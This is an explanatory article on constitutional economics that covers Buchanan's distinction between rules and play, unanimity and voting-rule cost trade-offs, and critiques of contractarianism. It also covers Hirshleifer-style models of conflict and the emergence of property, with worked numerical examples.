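# Rules of the Game and Play Within Them in Constitutional Economics

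## What is the difference between choosing rules and playing within them?

Constitutional economics is the branch of economics that studies the rules under which people deal with one another. It examines what different rules lead to, how people come to adopt them, and how they might adopt better ones. The American economist James M. Buchanan (1919–2013) did most to found the field, and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 1986 for that work. Its founding treatise is *The Calculus of Consent*, which he wrote with Gordon Tullock in 1962, but the field got its name only in the early 1980s, as Vanberg (2015) recounts in *Constitutional Political Economy*. Buchanan (2004), in an encyclopedia essay also titled *Constitutional Political Economy*, extends the word "constitution" beyond the basic law of a state to the rules of clubs, trade unions, companies, political parties and universities, which people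 could also have written differently.

### Two levels of choice

Before a poker game begins, the players have to agree on whether to play stud or draw. Once the cards are dealt, each player decides alone whether to fold or stay in. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) use these two decisions to distinguish the rules of the game from play within them, a distinction blurred in ordinary speech. The rules are the formal or informal constraints that determine what players may do and what happens if they do it. Play is what people and organizations choose while taking those rules as given. Choosing among rules, as when the players decide between stud and draw, is called constitutional choice.

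Most economists study play within given rules. Their textbook shopper has a budget, faces a list of prices and picks the best basket she can afford. Nobody asks whether she would like a smaller budget, because on the usual account having more options can never make a person worse off. Buchanan points out that economists who think this way can say little about why anyone would choose a constraint. Some people, such as dieters, restrain themselves for their own sake, but he thinks people mostly accept limits on their own conduct in exchange for the same limits on everyone else's. He compares this to giving up apples to get oranges, since I give up the liberty to take your things and in return you give up the liberty to take mine.

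Buchanan therefore argues throughout his work that people get a better game by improving the rules and should not wait for better players. In a 1983 passage that the Cato Institute reprints, he denied that politics improves through "the selection of morally superior agents". Brennan and Buchanan compare two approaches to social peace. They judge that the first, hoping that people come to love one another, has a dubious record of success. The second takes people as they are, "moral warts and all", and looks for rules under which they do each other good or at least little harm.

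The distinction is older than constitutional economics. David Hume advised anyone designing a government to assume that every man is a knave, and to arrange matters so that the knave's private interest still serves the public. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), treated political economy as a branch of the science of a legislator. Buchanan reads that book as a comparison of two sets of rules, mercantilist controls and open markets, with people equally self-interested under both. He admits that one can also read Smith as a forerunner of the utilitarians, who add up satisfactions across people, and that this reading nearly erases the distinction between rules and play. A third source is the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose 1896 work on just taxation Buchanan found by chance in 1948 and partly translated. Vanberg reports that Buchanan learned from it that economists should stop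 advising governments as if a benevolent despot employed them, and should examine the structure within which politicians decide. Rutledge Vining, Buchanan's colleague at the University of Virginia, added that a legislature can choose only statutes and regulations, not the income distribution or employment rate that results when people act under them.

### North's players and Ostrom's levels

Two other economists' vocabularies have become as common as Buchanan's. Douglass North, an economic historian, defined institutions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) as the humanly devised constraints that shape interaction. They include laws and contracts, as well as unwritten customs and codes of conduct. He distinguished them from organizations, which are groups of people with a common purpose, such as firms, parties, unions, churches and regulatory agencies. In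 North's usage, the statute that sets up a central bank is an institution and the bank itself is a player, though in everyday English people often call the bank an institution.

The distinction matters because organizations form to exploit the opportunities the rules offer, so the rules determine which skills a society accumulates. In North's example, if piracy pays best, people will found pirate organizations and invest in becoming better pirates.

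Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, distinguished three levels of choice rather than two in *Governing the Commons* (1990). A farmer on a shared canal makes an operational choice when he opens his sluice on Tuesday because it is his turn. The members of the canal association make a collective choice when they meet and vote on the rota, which sets the operational rule he follows. Whoever writes or amends the association's charter, which settles who can vote at that meeting and how large a majority they need, makes a constitutional choice. Ostrom observed that change is usually harder and slower at deeper levels, the deepest being the constitutional.

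Her scheme helps settle whether a legislature that passes a law is choosing rules or playing within them, a question that Buchanan's card-game analogy obscures. In an example from Brennan and Buchanan, a landowner who burns brush on his own land is playing within a property rule. If the legislature outlaws brush burning, it changes the landowner's rules, but its members are playing within the rule that a simple majority decides. Whether an act counts as choosing rules or playing within them therefore depends on whose choice is at issue and what that person has to take as given when choosing.

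### Two farmers

A small game with made-up numbers shows why the distinction matters. Each season, two neighboring farmers each choose whether to produce (grow a crop) or raid (neglect their own field and rob the other). If both produce, each ends with 10. If one raids while the other produces, the raider ends with 12 and the victim with 2. If both raid, each ends with 4.

Suppose first that there is no rule. If a farmer's neighbour produces, the farmer gets 10 by producing and 12 by raiding. If the neighbour raids, he gets 2 by producing and 4 by raiding. Raiding is better by 2 whatever the neighbour does, so two sensible farmers both raid and end with 4 each, although they could have had 10 each. Raiding is wasteful because a lone raider gains 2 while his victim loses 8, which reduces their combined total from 20 to 14. When both raid, the total falls to 8.

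Now add a rule: whoever raids risks a fine of 5. If a raider pays it with probability *p*, raiding costs him 5*p* on average. The temptation was 2, so producing becomes the better play once 5*p* exceeds 2, that is, once *p* is above 0.4. (This assumes that a farmer cares only about his average result; a nervous one would give up raiding at lower odds.) With even odds of paying the fine, one farmer's results look like this:

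| | He produces | He raids, no rule | He raids, fine of 5 half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour produces | 10 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Neighbour raids | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

The farmers in the last column are as selfish as those in the middle one, but with the rule in place both produce, and each has 10 instead of 4. Each would therefore give up as much as 6 a season to have the rule, so together they could give a watchman up to 12. His wage has to come out of the harvest, because a fine that deters every raid brings in no money.

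A farmer can vote for a rule and later break it without being a hypocrite. He would most like a rule that binds only his neighbour, since that gives him 12, but the neighbour will refuse because he would get 2 under it and gets 4 with no rule at all. Both will vote for the rule that binds them both. But suppose that on some moonless night the first farmer puts the odds of a fine at one in five. Raiding would then give him 12 less an expected fine of 1, or 11, against 10 for staying at home, so he breaks the rule he voted for. His vote settled what both farmers would do, while on the night he settles only what he will do himself, so it is in his interest to support the rule in the first case and break it in the second. This pattern of rewards is the prisoners' dilemma, and Brennan and Buchanan draw the same moral from their own version of it. They argue that a rule-breaker need not be deviant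 or irrational, and that if anything we need to explain why people keep an agreed rule that no one enforces.

They add that only the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes matters. If one farmer's payoffs were multiplied by a hundred, both farmers would still need a rule. But the size of the payoffs affects whether a penalty works, so a rule that holds among equals can fail when one player has much more to gain by breaking it. The large farmer's temptation would grow from 2 to 200, and a fine of 5 would no longer deter him.

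Once the raiding stops, the farmers can gain further by trading one's wheat for the other's wool. A positive-sum exchange is one that leaves every party better off in its own judgement. The parties' own judgement matters because nobody else can see the gain. In an example from Brennan and Buchanan, an observer finds one person with five apples and six oranges and another with ten apples and nine oranges. The observer cannot tell from the fruit whether anything good has happened, because the first person may have stolen the six oranges, or the two may have traded freely, in which case each presumably preferred what he got. The rules people followed are often the only evidence of whether the outcome served them.

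Trade has transaction costs, however, which are the costs of finding a partner, measuring what one is buying (checking whether wool is damp or a sack is full, for example), and making and enforcing the agreement. North put these costs at the centre of his economics because rules can lower them, or raise them so much that a trade that would have pleased both sides never takes place.

The third term is rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Suppose a farmer would keep growing wheat on his field as long as he earned 10 a season. The village council then makes him the only licensed seller of grain, which raises his earnings to 13. The extra 3 is rent. The licence hasn't led him to grow more wheat, but he would spend up to 3 a season to keep it.

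### Where the distinction runs into trouble

The farmers have a single obvious rule to choose, and both gain equally from it. Brennan and Buchanan use traffic to show that people can also disagree over which rule to adopt. Whether people drive on the left or the right hardly matters so long as everyone does the same, and few drivers are tempted to defect. But at a crossroads, a driver who usually arrives from the right wants "give way to the right", while one who usually arrives from the left wants the reverse. Both prefer either rule to none, but they can still quarrel for years over which one. They disagree less when each expects to arrive sometimes from one side and sometimes from the other. Buchanan rests much of his hope for agreement, even unanimous agreement, on that kind of uncertainty about one's own future position.

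Someone also has to draft a better rule and argue for it, and everyone benefits whether they helped or not. Brennan and Buchanan concede that self-interest alone cannot explain why anybody would do this work, so they appeal to a shared regard for the public good. This is awkward because they set out to design a programme that did not depend on better people. They reply that public spirit requires less sacrifice in choosing rules, because a general rule offers its author little private gain to give up, whereas a farmer who refrains from raiding an undefended neighbour gives up 2 every season. That seems right, but the programme still needs some citizens who are a little more public-spirited than the farmers.

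The arithmetic above assumed that a watchman catches raiders and collects 5 from them. But anyone strong enough to do that is also strong enough to raid, so the watchman is a player too, with his own reason to take the harvest. Hiring a second watchman to watch the first raises the same problem with the second. This is why many later theorists count a rule as real only where everyone, including the enforcer, does best by following it.

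Players may also try to change the rules. The holder of the grain licence, for example, has 3 a season to spend on influencing the council. Brennan and Buchanan grant that the line between rules and outcomes blurs in politics, since much the same politicians produce both, and they think the basic rules are most at risk where that line is hard to see. Changing rules often is also harmful in itself, because a rule works by letting people predict each other. If drivers tossed a coin each morning to decide the side of the road, they would have no rule at all. A community may therefore do well to keep a second-best rule that everyone knows, although keeping it also protects whoever profits from it.

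Martin and Thomas (2015) argue in *The Treason of Rules* that political entrepreneurs can defeat a constitutional limit without attacking it openly, by adding new rules around it while the old text stays in place. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay went further. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* sets out his argument that a bare majority that wants a constitutional change will get it, through reinterpretation if amendment is too hard, and that requiring a larger majority only raises the number of people it has to bribe. The article finds nothing in the last century and a half of American constitutional history to refute him. But this history supports him less than it seems to, because limits that took so long to wear down must have constrained somebody in the meantime.

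## How can people with opposed interests agree on rules?

The two farmers could agree easily because the fine bound them equally and each gained 6 from it. Most rules favour some people over others, and those people often know it. Buchanan nevertheless thought that people with opposed interests could in principle agree on rules unanimously, and that only their agreement could show that the rules were good. Philosophers call such a theory contractarian because it treats political rules as the terms of a contract among the people who live under them.

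### Why agreement is the test

Buchanan starts from the premise that individuals are the only source of value. A nation has no purposes beyond those of its members, and an adviser has no standard of his own for weighing one member's purposes against another's. Viktor Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, restates this premise and separates it from libertarianism. On his reading, Buchanan cared more about people's sovereignty than their liberty. Someone who votes to tax himself has less liberty afterwards, but nobody has overruled him. Buchanan therefore accepts restrictive arrangements as readily as free markets, provided the people who live under them chose them.

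If the premise holds, an economist can tell whether a policy is good only by asking whether the people affected agreed to it, not by inspecting its results. Vanberg quotes Buchanan and Tullock: "The only test for the presence of mutual gains is agreement."

Buchanan wanted the winners from a reform to actually compensate the losers, and the losers to consent, as Munger and Georg Vanberg (2021) explain in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*. Many economists approve of a reform if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. Buchanan doubted that people have settled preferences before they choose, and he thought that even if they do, an outsider can only guess at them. He and Tullock therefore treat an economist's proposal as a hypothesis in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, with consensus as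 evidence for it and dissent as evidence against it.

Compensation matters because hardly any change benefits everyone directly. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke harms the houses around it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the smoke does 50 of damage to the neighbours and a filter would cost the factory 30. The factory will vote against a law that makes it buy the filter. But it will vote for a law that taxes the neighbours 40 and gives it the money on condition that it installs one, because it then gains 10. The neighbours also gain 10. If the smoke did only 20 of damage, no payment could satisfy both sides, and Buchanan and Tullock would conclude that no mutual gain was possible.

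Wicksell had applied the same idea to public spending. Suppose a bridge costs 30 and is worth 25, 8 and 3 to three villagers. If each has to pay 10, only one votes for it, although it is worth 36 to them together. If they pay 21, 7 and 2, all three vote for it. Wicksell suggested that many projects that cannot win a bare majority under the usual taxes would pass quickly under a rule close to unanimity, because their sponsors would have to look for tax shares that suited everybody. But the villager who values the bridge at 25 has a reason to claim that he values it at only 20, since it would still be built and the other two would pay more of the bill.

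### Uncertainty about one's own position

Haggling of this kind is fierce because each villager knows exactly what the bridge is worth to him. Buchanan's main argument is that people know much less about what a rule is worth to them. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer, who will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because it almost certainly makes him poorer. He might still support a rule that stopped the government from interfering with any price, because he buys feed, fuel and machinery as well as selling milk, and cannot easily work out whether he would gain or lose.

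The more cases a rule covers and the longer people expect it to last, the harder it is for them to predict whether it will help or hurt them. Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty. A person behind it has to consider every position he might occupy, so self-interest alone leads him toward rules that are tolerable from all of them. Buchanan and Tullock remark that when choosing rules under this uncertainty, an entirely selfish person and an entirely altruistic one may behave alike.

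Uncertainty also makes people cautious. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule under which a lottery picks one citizen, who may then imprison anybody for as long as he likes. Every citizen has the same chance of winning, so the rule is fair in a sense, but almost everyone would reject it because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the *Calculus*, Buchanan and Tullock ask what someone would need to do to push a rule that served only his own faction. He would have to foresee which issues will come up and how the best general rule would settle them. He would also have to find a different rule whose gains for him on some issues outweighed his losses on the rest, and persuade everyone else to accept it. They grant that people can often foresee the issues and find a rule that would help them on a few, but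 they think that the full calculation is usually too difficult for anyone and that the others will refuse the rule. People will still disagree about how a given rule would work, but Buchanan and Tullock regard that as a difference of opinion, which argument can narrow, whereas argument does little to resolve a conflict of interest, such as when someone stands to lose his milk subsidy.

The philosopher John Rawls made a similar device, the veil of ignorance, famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil deprives the parties to an imagined agreement of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances, so they don't know whether they are rich or poor, or what century they live in. Rawls stipulates this ignorance to find out what impartial people would regard as just. Buchanan's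 choosers, by contrast, know who they are today but are unsure where a rule will leave them in twenty years.

Buchanan's veil is therefore thinner and guarantees less, but it exists outside thought experiments, and people can thicken it. In his Nobel lecture, which Munger and Vanberg quote, Buchanan argued that anyone who expects a rule to last through many later decisions is already behind a partial veil. Delaying when a rule takes effect helps for the same reason. Under the United States Constitution, a change in congressional pay can take effect only after the next House election, so a representative who votes for a raise cannot be sure of still being in office to receive it.

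### How large a majority?

One rule people have to choose is how many of them must consent before the group acts. Buchanan and Tullock analyse this choice as a trade-off between two costs, as seen by a person who does not know which side of future votes he will be on.

External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others take against his interests. If any one citizen could order public works at everyone's expense, each would order repairs to his own street, and the town would spend far too much on roads. The more people who must consent, the fewer such decisions pass. External costs are zero under unanimity because each person can veto anything that harms him.

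Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. When that number is small, nobody can hold out for much, because the others can turn to someone else. Near unanimity, the others need almost every voter's consent, so a voter can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock count the value of bargains that are never made as part of these costs, and suspect that in large groups the total could approach infinity. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call these costs the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

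Let *x* be the share of the group that must consent. Suppose the external costs are 100(1 − *x*)² and the decision costs are 50*x*². (The formulas are only an illustration, since the *Calculus* draws its curves without equations.) As *x* rises, external costs fall at a rate of 200(1 − *x*) and decision costs rise at a rate of 100*x*. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, at *x* = 2/3. If the external costs double to 200(1 − *x*)², the total is lowest at *x* = 0.8.

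| Share who must consent | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Two thirds | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Four fifths | 4 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| Everyone | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A bare majority works better than unanimity when the stakes are ordinary, but worse when they double. A sensible person would therefore want different rules for different matters, and Buchanan and Tullock think a community that applied one voting rule to everything would hardly have a constitution at all. They expect people to demand near unanimity for changes to property rights, where one bad decision can ruin someone. In their example, a local zoning board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it lets an owner put his land to a new use. Laws that treat everyone alike reduce external costs, which makes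 a smaller majority safe.

The voting rule also affects what people will let a government do. Suppose that leaving some activity in private hands costs each person 36. In the first version of the example, collective action costs less than that only if the share of voters who must agree is between about 53 and 80 per cent. The same person would rationally entrust the activity to a government that needs 60 per cent for each decision, but not to one that needs 51 or 90 per cent. Buchanan and Tullock complain that scholars who recommend state action tend to assume, without noticing it, that the state acts by unanimous consent.

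In the example, majority rule is best only if the two costs happen to carry equal weight, and Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49. This goes slightly too far, because under a 49 per cent rule two opposed groups could pass contradictory laws, so decision costs plausibly jump just below one half. Buchanan and Tullock accept that such a jump would make majority rule special, but they leave it to others to prove that it exists.

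Another defence of majority rule is a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. When there are two options, majority rule is the only method that treats the options equally, treats the voters equally, and breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains support. Munger and Vanberg use five voters to show how a two-thirds rule fails the first requirement. If three want a change and two don't, the existing arrangement stays, because three of five is less than two thirds. It also stays if all five reverse their views. Someone who chooses rules by the harm he expects from them can reply that he has no interest in treating options equally. He wants to compare the harm of being outvoted with the harm of being blocked.

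People also need a rule for choosing the voting rule, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock recognize this regress and simply assume unanimity at the last stage. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) points out that unanimity might mean that any group whose members agree may act without the rest, as when ten families form a club and hire a guard. It might also mean that nobody may act until the whole community has authorized it. Buchanan and Tullock at least implicitly assume the second meaning. This makes the community as a whole the source of authority, which is an odd starting point for thinkers who locate all value in individuals.

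### Consent that nobody gave

Hume objected to social contract theories long before Buchanan wrote, observing that real governments hardly ever rest on consent. Defenders usually answer that people would have agreed to the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes such theorists as taking everyone's agreement to show that the rules are legitimate, just or binding. Hypothetical agreement is least able to show that rules are binding. If I would have sold you my horse for 100 yesterday, had you asked, you still have no right to collect it today.

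In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan conceded that his account of the contract applied only to a community whose members live forever. Real communities are always gaining members who had no part in the bargain. In the week of Buchanan's ninetieth birthday, a blogger at Econlib called contractarianism a just-so story for rationalizing the status quo and was delighted to find that Buchanan freely agreed. Buchanan had written in a 1972 essay that a science exists, to some extent, to give people psychologically satisfying explanations of what they see around them.

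One can still judge an existing rule by asking whether it could have come out of a general agreement. Some rules, like the lottery for a jailer, plainly could not. Viktor Vanberg claims no more than this in his restatement of the programme, which he presents as a conditional: if people want to live together to their mutual advantage, these rules are likely to serve them. Any claim about which rules do serve them is a factual conjecture, open to criticism like any other.

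This version avoids the objection about the horse because it does not claim that anyone promised anything. But it is weaker, because showing that a rule is probably good for a citizen does not explain why he must obey it. Brennan and Buchanan thought that people may have a duty to keep rules they never accepted while they work to change them, but that duty needs some support other than consent. The political theorist Russell Hardin dropped the contract and treated a constitution as a means of coordination.

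### Who gains from a veto

Unanimity also favours whoever benefits from present arrangements. In the factory example, the neighbours paid the factory 40 to stop harming them because the law let it smoke. If they had started with a right to clean air, the factory would have had to buy the filter itself, since smoking would have meant paying them at least 50. The filter is installed either way, but the neighbours are 40 poorer if the law lets the factory smoke, and a unanimity rule preserves whichever law already exists. Similarly, to abolish the farmer's grain licence by unanimous vote, the other villagers must buy him out, even if he got it by bribing the council.

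Buchanan replied in a 1975 exchange with the economist Warren Samuels. He did not think that the status quo was good, but he objected to economists who design a better society and imagine someone imposing it. He asked what entitled him or Samuels to make their own values the test for everyone else. Munger and Vanberg, who quote the exchange, build on this to argue that critics who want to override a veto need a measure of legitimacy that does not depend on agreement, and have to say where they got it. In an earlier defence, *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective* (2004), Viktor Vanberg complains that both sides of the debate have confused separate issues. Every reform has to start from the status quo, but it doesn't follow that the status quo is fair.

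The challenge is strong against a critic who claims special insight into justice. It is weaker against the villagers, who can answer that the licence holder's veto imposes his values on them. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, in which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not necessary for a change to be legitimate. Under that reading, a government that frees slaves without their owners' consent may be doing right, though Buchanan's economics has no way to assess it. This is easier to accept than the strict version, but it means the theory cannot be used to judge many of the reforms that people most admire.

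Some critics think the purpose of constitutional economics is to protect existing holdings. The historian Nancy MacLean argued in *Democracy in Chains* (2017) that Buchanan built his programme to protect the property of the wealthy from democratic majorities, and she traced its origins to white Virginia's resistance to school desegregation. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Steven Teles, who do not share Buchanan's politics, replied that her account of a conspiracy rested on selective quotation. Munger called the book speculative historical fiction.

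Buchanan's motives are disputed, but the *Calculus* states fairly plainly where its argument leads. Buchanan and Tullock wrote in 1962 that constitutional bans on many kinds of market intervention had disappeared over the previous three decades, and that a rational person might want renewed restraints. MacLean is therefore right that the programme would make it harder for majorities to interfere with property. Buchanan and Tullock would reply that this protects everyone who might one day be outvoted, including the owner of a small house in the path of a road. Georg Vanberg (2021) begins his discussion of the apparent conflict between constitutional limits and democracy with Hayek's claim that people control the general character of their political order better by committing themselves to lasting principles than by deciding each issue as it comes up.

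The cost model can represent this conflict because it counts blocked laws among the decision costs. A large landowner who fears expropriation might put his external costs at 400(1 − *x*)² and his decision costs at 50*x*², which makes his best threshold 89 per cent. A labourer who owns little and hopes for new laws might put his external costs at 100(1 − *x*)² and his decision costs at 100*x*², which makes his best threshold 50 per cent. The model doesn't show whose figures are right. To explain how the two could agree on a rule, Buchanan has to assume that neither man knows whether he or his grandchildren will be landowners or labourers.

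### When people know which side they will be on

People often know, or have a good idea, whether a rule will favor them. Buchanan's argument needs some uncertainty about this, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a rule lets whoever wins a vote take 10 from each loser, and each winner gains only 6 because collecting the money wastes the rest. Someone who expects to win with probability *p* gains 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.625. Even a person who expects to win six votes in ten will therefore vote against the rule, so the veil of uncertainty can be fairly thin. But a member of a permanent majority, who expects to win nine in ten, gains an average of 4.4 per vote and will want to keep the rule. Requiring unanimity at the constitutional stage would let the minority refuse it, but would give the majority no reason to agree to anything fairer.

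Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion in which one group already has the upper hand, since on economic grounds a dominant group would never choose to share power equally. They added that this limitation should not be exaggerated, because coalitions shift as long as people can move between groups. But the description fitted Virginia in 1962, where Buchanan was teaching and where a poll tax and segregated schools still kept black citizens subordinate. Agreements between unequal groups also tend to reflect the inequality. The political scientist Barry Weingast, whom Munger and Vanberg cite, distinguishes limits on government that everyone values, such as freedom of assembly, from limits that powerful groups demand as a condition of taking part. The other groups often accept these demands because the alternative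 is no democracy. Such a pact may be unanimous and leave everyone better off, but it is poor evidence that the terms were fair.

Buchanan's remedy is to have people vote on broader and longer-lasting rules, which thicken the veil of uncertainty by making it harder for them to predict how they will be affected. A dairy farmer who would never give up his subsidy alone may accept a general end to subsidies. This remedy seems right for interests that change over a lifetime, such as being a borrower or a lender. It helps much less with characteristics that people keep and pass on to their children.

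### Who does the work?

Brennan and Buchanan admitted that self-interest cannot explain who drafts and promotes better rules, and this is still true. Such rules are public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them. A calculation shows how weak the incentive to help is.

Suppose a new rule would be worth £10 to each of a million citizens, and one citizen could raise its chance of adoption by one in ten thousand by giving up a year of her spare time, which she values at £500. Her effort would be worth £1,000 to the community, twice the value of her time, but only a tenth of a penny to her. A merchant who spends £500 on a one-in-ten chance of a privilege worth £10,000 also has an expected return of £1,000, but he keeps all of it. A purely self-interested population would therefore lobby heavily for privileges and do almost no work on general rules, even though both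 may return the same amount for the effort.

In a 1989 essay, Buchanan gave the name "ethic of constitutional citizenship" to the public spirit that he and Brennan had fallen back on. He argued that each citizen has an obligation to take part in a continuing discussion of the basic rules, alongside his ordinary life within them. He distinguished this from everyday decency, since a person can be honest and tolerant in all his dealings and still fail in this obligation by never attending to the upkeep of the constitution. Buchanan thought that this sense of responsibility had eroded, and that the inherited rules were in danger both from people who exploit them and from neglect.

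Vanberg emphasizes this ethic in his restatement and reports Buchanan's view that citizens in a self-governing community must encourage it in one another. But encouraging it is also unpaid work that benefits everybody, so people have the same incentive to leave it to others. The only exceptions are people who enjoy arguing about constitutions or already believe they owe their fellow citizens the effort, and Buchanan never explained how a community with too few such people could get more.

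## Why must violence be controlled before competition can be productive?

The villagers who bargained over the bridge owned the money they offered, and none of them could rob the others. Buchanan assumes this much order in his account of how people agree on rules. Without it, people still compete, but they compete to take goods as well as to produce them, and the effort they put into taking goods doesn't produce any more of them.

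### The cost of arming

The two farmers in the earlier example each chose between growing a crop and raiding. People who fear robbery usually divide their time between working and providing for weapons, walls and guard duty. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled that choice in the late 1980s. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) sets out a simple version in which two countries choose between guns and butter. He uses "anarchy" to mean only that no higher authority enforces the parties' agreements.

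Suppose each of two parties has *R* days of work. They spend *G*₁ and *G*₂ days on arms, and every other day's work yields one sack of grain. They then contest all the grain that both have grown, and each gets a share equal to its share of the arms. Party 1 ends with

*V*₁ = *G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) × (2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂).

One more day on arms gives party 1 a larger share of a smaller harvest. It does best where the gain equals the loss:

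*G*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² × (2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂) = *G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂).

The left side is the extra share party 1 would win by spending another day on arms, multiplied by the harvest. The right side is party 1's share of the sack it could have grown that day instead. Since the parties are alike, both choose the same amount *G*, and the equation reduces to (*R* − *G*)/2*G* = 1/2, which gives *G* = *R*/2. Each party spends half its time on arms, so together they grow half of what they could.

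With 12 days each, both parties spend 6 on arms and end with 6 sacks, although they would have had 12 each if neither had armed. Neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. If one party spent 5 days on arms while the other stayed at 6, it would get 5/11 of 13 sacks, and if it spent 7 days, it would get 7/13 of 11 sacks, both about 5.9. A party that disarmed completely would lose everything to a neighbour with any arms.

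Superiority in arms matters more in some kinds of fighting than in others. Economists represent this by raising each side's arms to a power *m*, so that party 1's share becomes *G*₁ᵐ/(*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ). Skaperdas suggests that *m* was higher for the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for medieval feudal levies. The same calculation now gives *G* = *mR*/(1 + *m*) and leaves each party with *R*/(1 + *m*). For *R* = 12:

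| Power *m* | Days each spends on arms | Sacks each ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |

A party that needs 4 sacks to stay alive can't survive in the last row. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues along these lines that anarchy is a kind of order, but a fragile one. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum for survival. Otherwise it dissolves into formlessness or gives way to a more organized system, such as a hierarchy.

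This loss can occur even if the parties never fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) show in *Economics of Conflict* that once both sides have armed, each usually prefers dividing the grain to fighting over it, because war destroys part of the harvest and most people dislike gambling everything on a battle. But the division depends on what each side could win by force, so both keep their weapons. Armed peace may therefore be almost as wasteful as war. War becomes more likely when the two sides believe different things about their situation.

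The figure of one half follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victory. Some versions of the model also do not make arming inevitable. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer considered a contest whose outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. An unarmed party then keeps some chance of winning, and neither side arms if weapons make little enough difference.

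### Unequal contestants

If one party has 16 days of work and the other 8, each still spends 6 on arms (when *m* is 1) and ends with 6 sacks. The poorer party has less to lose by neglecting its fields, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested it in the laboratory in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998). They paired participants with unequal endowments, and each participant divided their endowment between production and fighting over the joint product. As the model predicts, the poorer player tended to catch up when greater fighting effort brought little advantage and to fall behind when it brought a large one.

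When the parties differ in productivity, the more productive one can end up with less. Suppose again that both have 12 days, but that party 1 grows four sacks of grain a day and party 2 only one. Each day spent on arms now reduces party 1's harvest by four sacks and party 2's by one. In equilibrium, party 1 spends 5 days on arms and party 2 spends 10. Party 1 grows 28 sacks and party 2 grows 2, but party 1 gets only 10 of the 30 sacks and party 2 gets 20.

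Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who fed them through much of history. Skaperdas adds the example of Central Asian tribes, who repeatedly conquered richer, more settled states. He also cites work by Gonzalez showing that people may reject a better technique even when it is free, because adopting it would make them a more attractive target and a weaker opponent. According to both surveys, the less productive side comes out ahead only under some assumptions about production, but when property is insecure, becoming more productive can leave a person worse off.

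### From a balance of force to property

Buchanan made this kind of contest the starting point of his theory of law. In 1972 his colleague Winston Bush organized weekly workshops on the theory of anarchy, where participants asked whether anarchy could have an equilibrium (Liberty Fund, 2013). Buchanan (1975) developed his own answer from these discussions in *The Limits of Liberty*. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt calls it logically prior to *The Calculus of Consent*, published thirteen years earlier, because the later book describes the position from which people begin to bargain.

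In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan imagines two people on an island who produce goods, guard them and steal from each other. Each adjusts his effort until he can't gain by changing it. Buchanan follows Bush in calling the resulting division of goods the "natural distribution". Nobody has a right to anything at this stage, but each knows roughly what he can keep, so each has something to bargain with. Both could gain by spending less on defence and theft, so their first contract is a mutual reduction in arms. The contract doesn't require either to admit that the other's goods are rightfully his.

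They might go further and agree to end all theft, so that each keeps whatever he produces. Buchanan expects such a rule to attract people because it is simple and clear to everyone, whereas a finely adjusted compromise would take a lot of haggling. John Locke had treated a person's claim to the product of his own labour as a natural right, but in Buchanan's account it is one possible term of a peace treaty, which the two sides accept only if both gain.

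The two parties may not both gain from a ban on theft. In the example above, party 2 gets 20 sacks by fighting and would grow only 12 if nobody stole, so it has no reason to accept a ban. Party 1 gets 10 by fighting and would have 48 under the ban, so it can make both better off by offering party 2 between 8 and 38 sacks to accept. Buchanan uses diagrams to reach the same conclusion, that a system of property may have to begin with a transfer to those who would otherwise live by stealing.

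If the difference in strength is much greater, the terms can be far worse for the weak. The strong may prefer to let the weak live and work, and then seize what they produce. Buchanan admits that the parties might then settle on "something similar to the slave contract". The weak would work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence, and both would save the effort of fighting. He includes this case to make the analysis fully general, since he aims to explain how rights could emerge without assuming that people start as equals.

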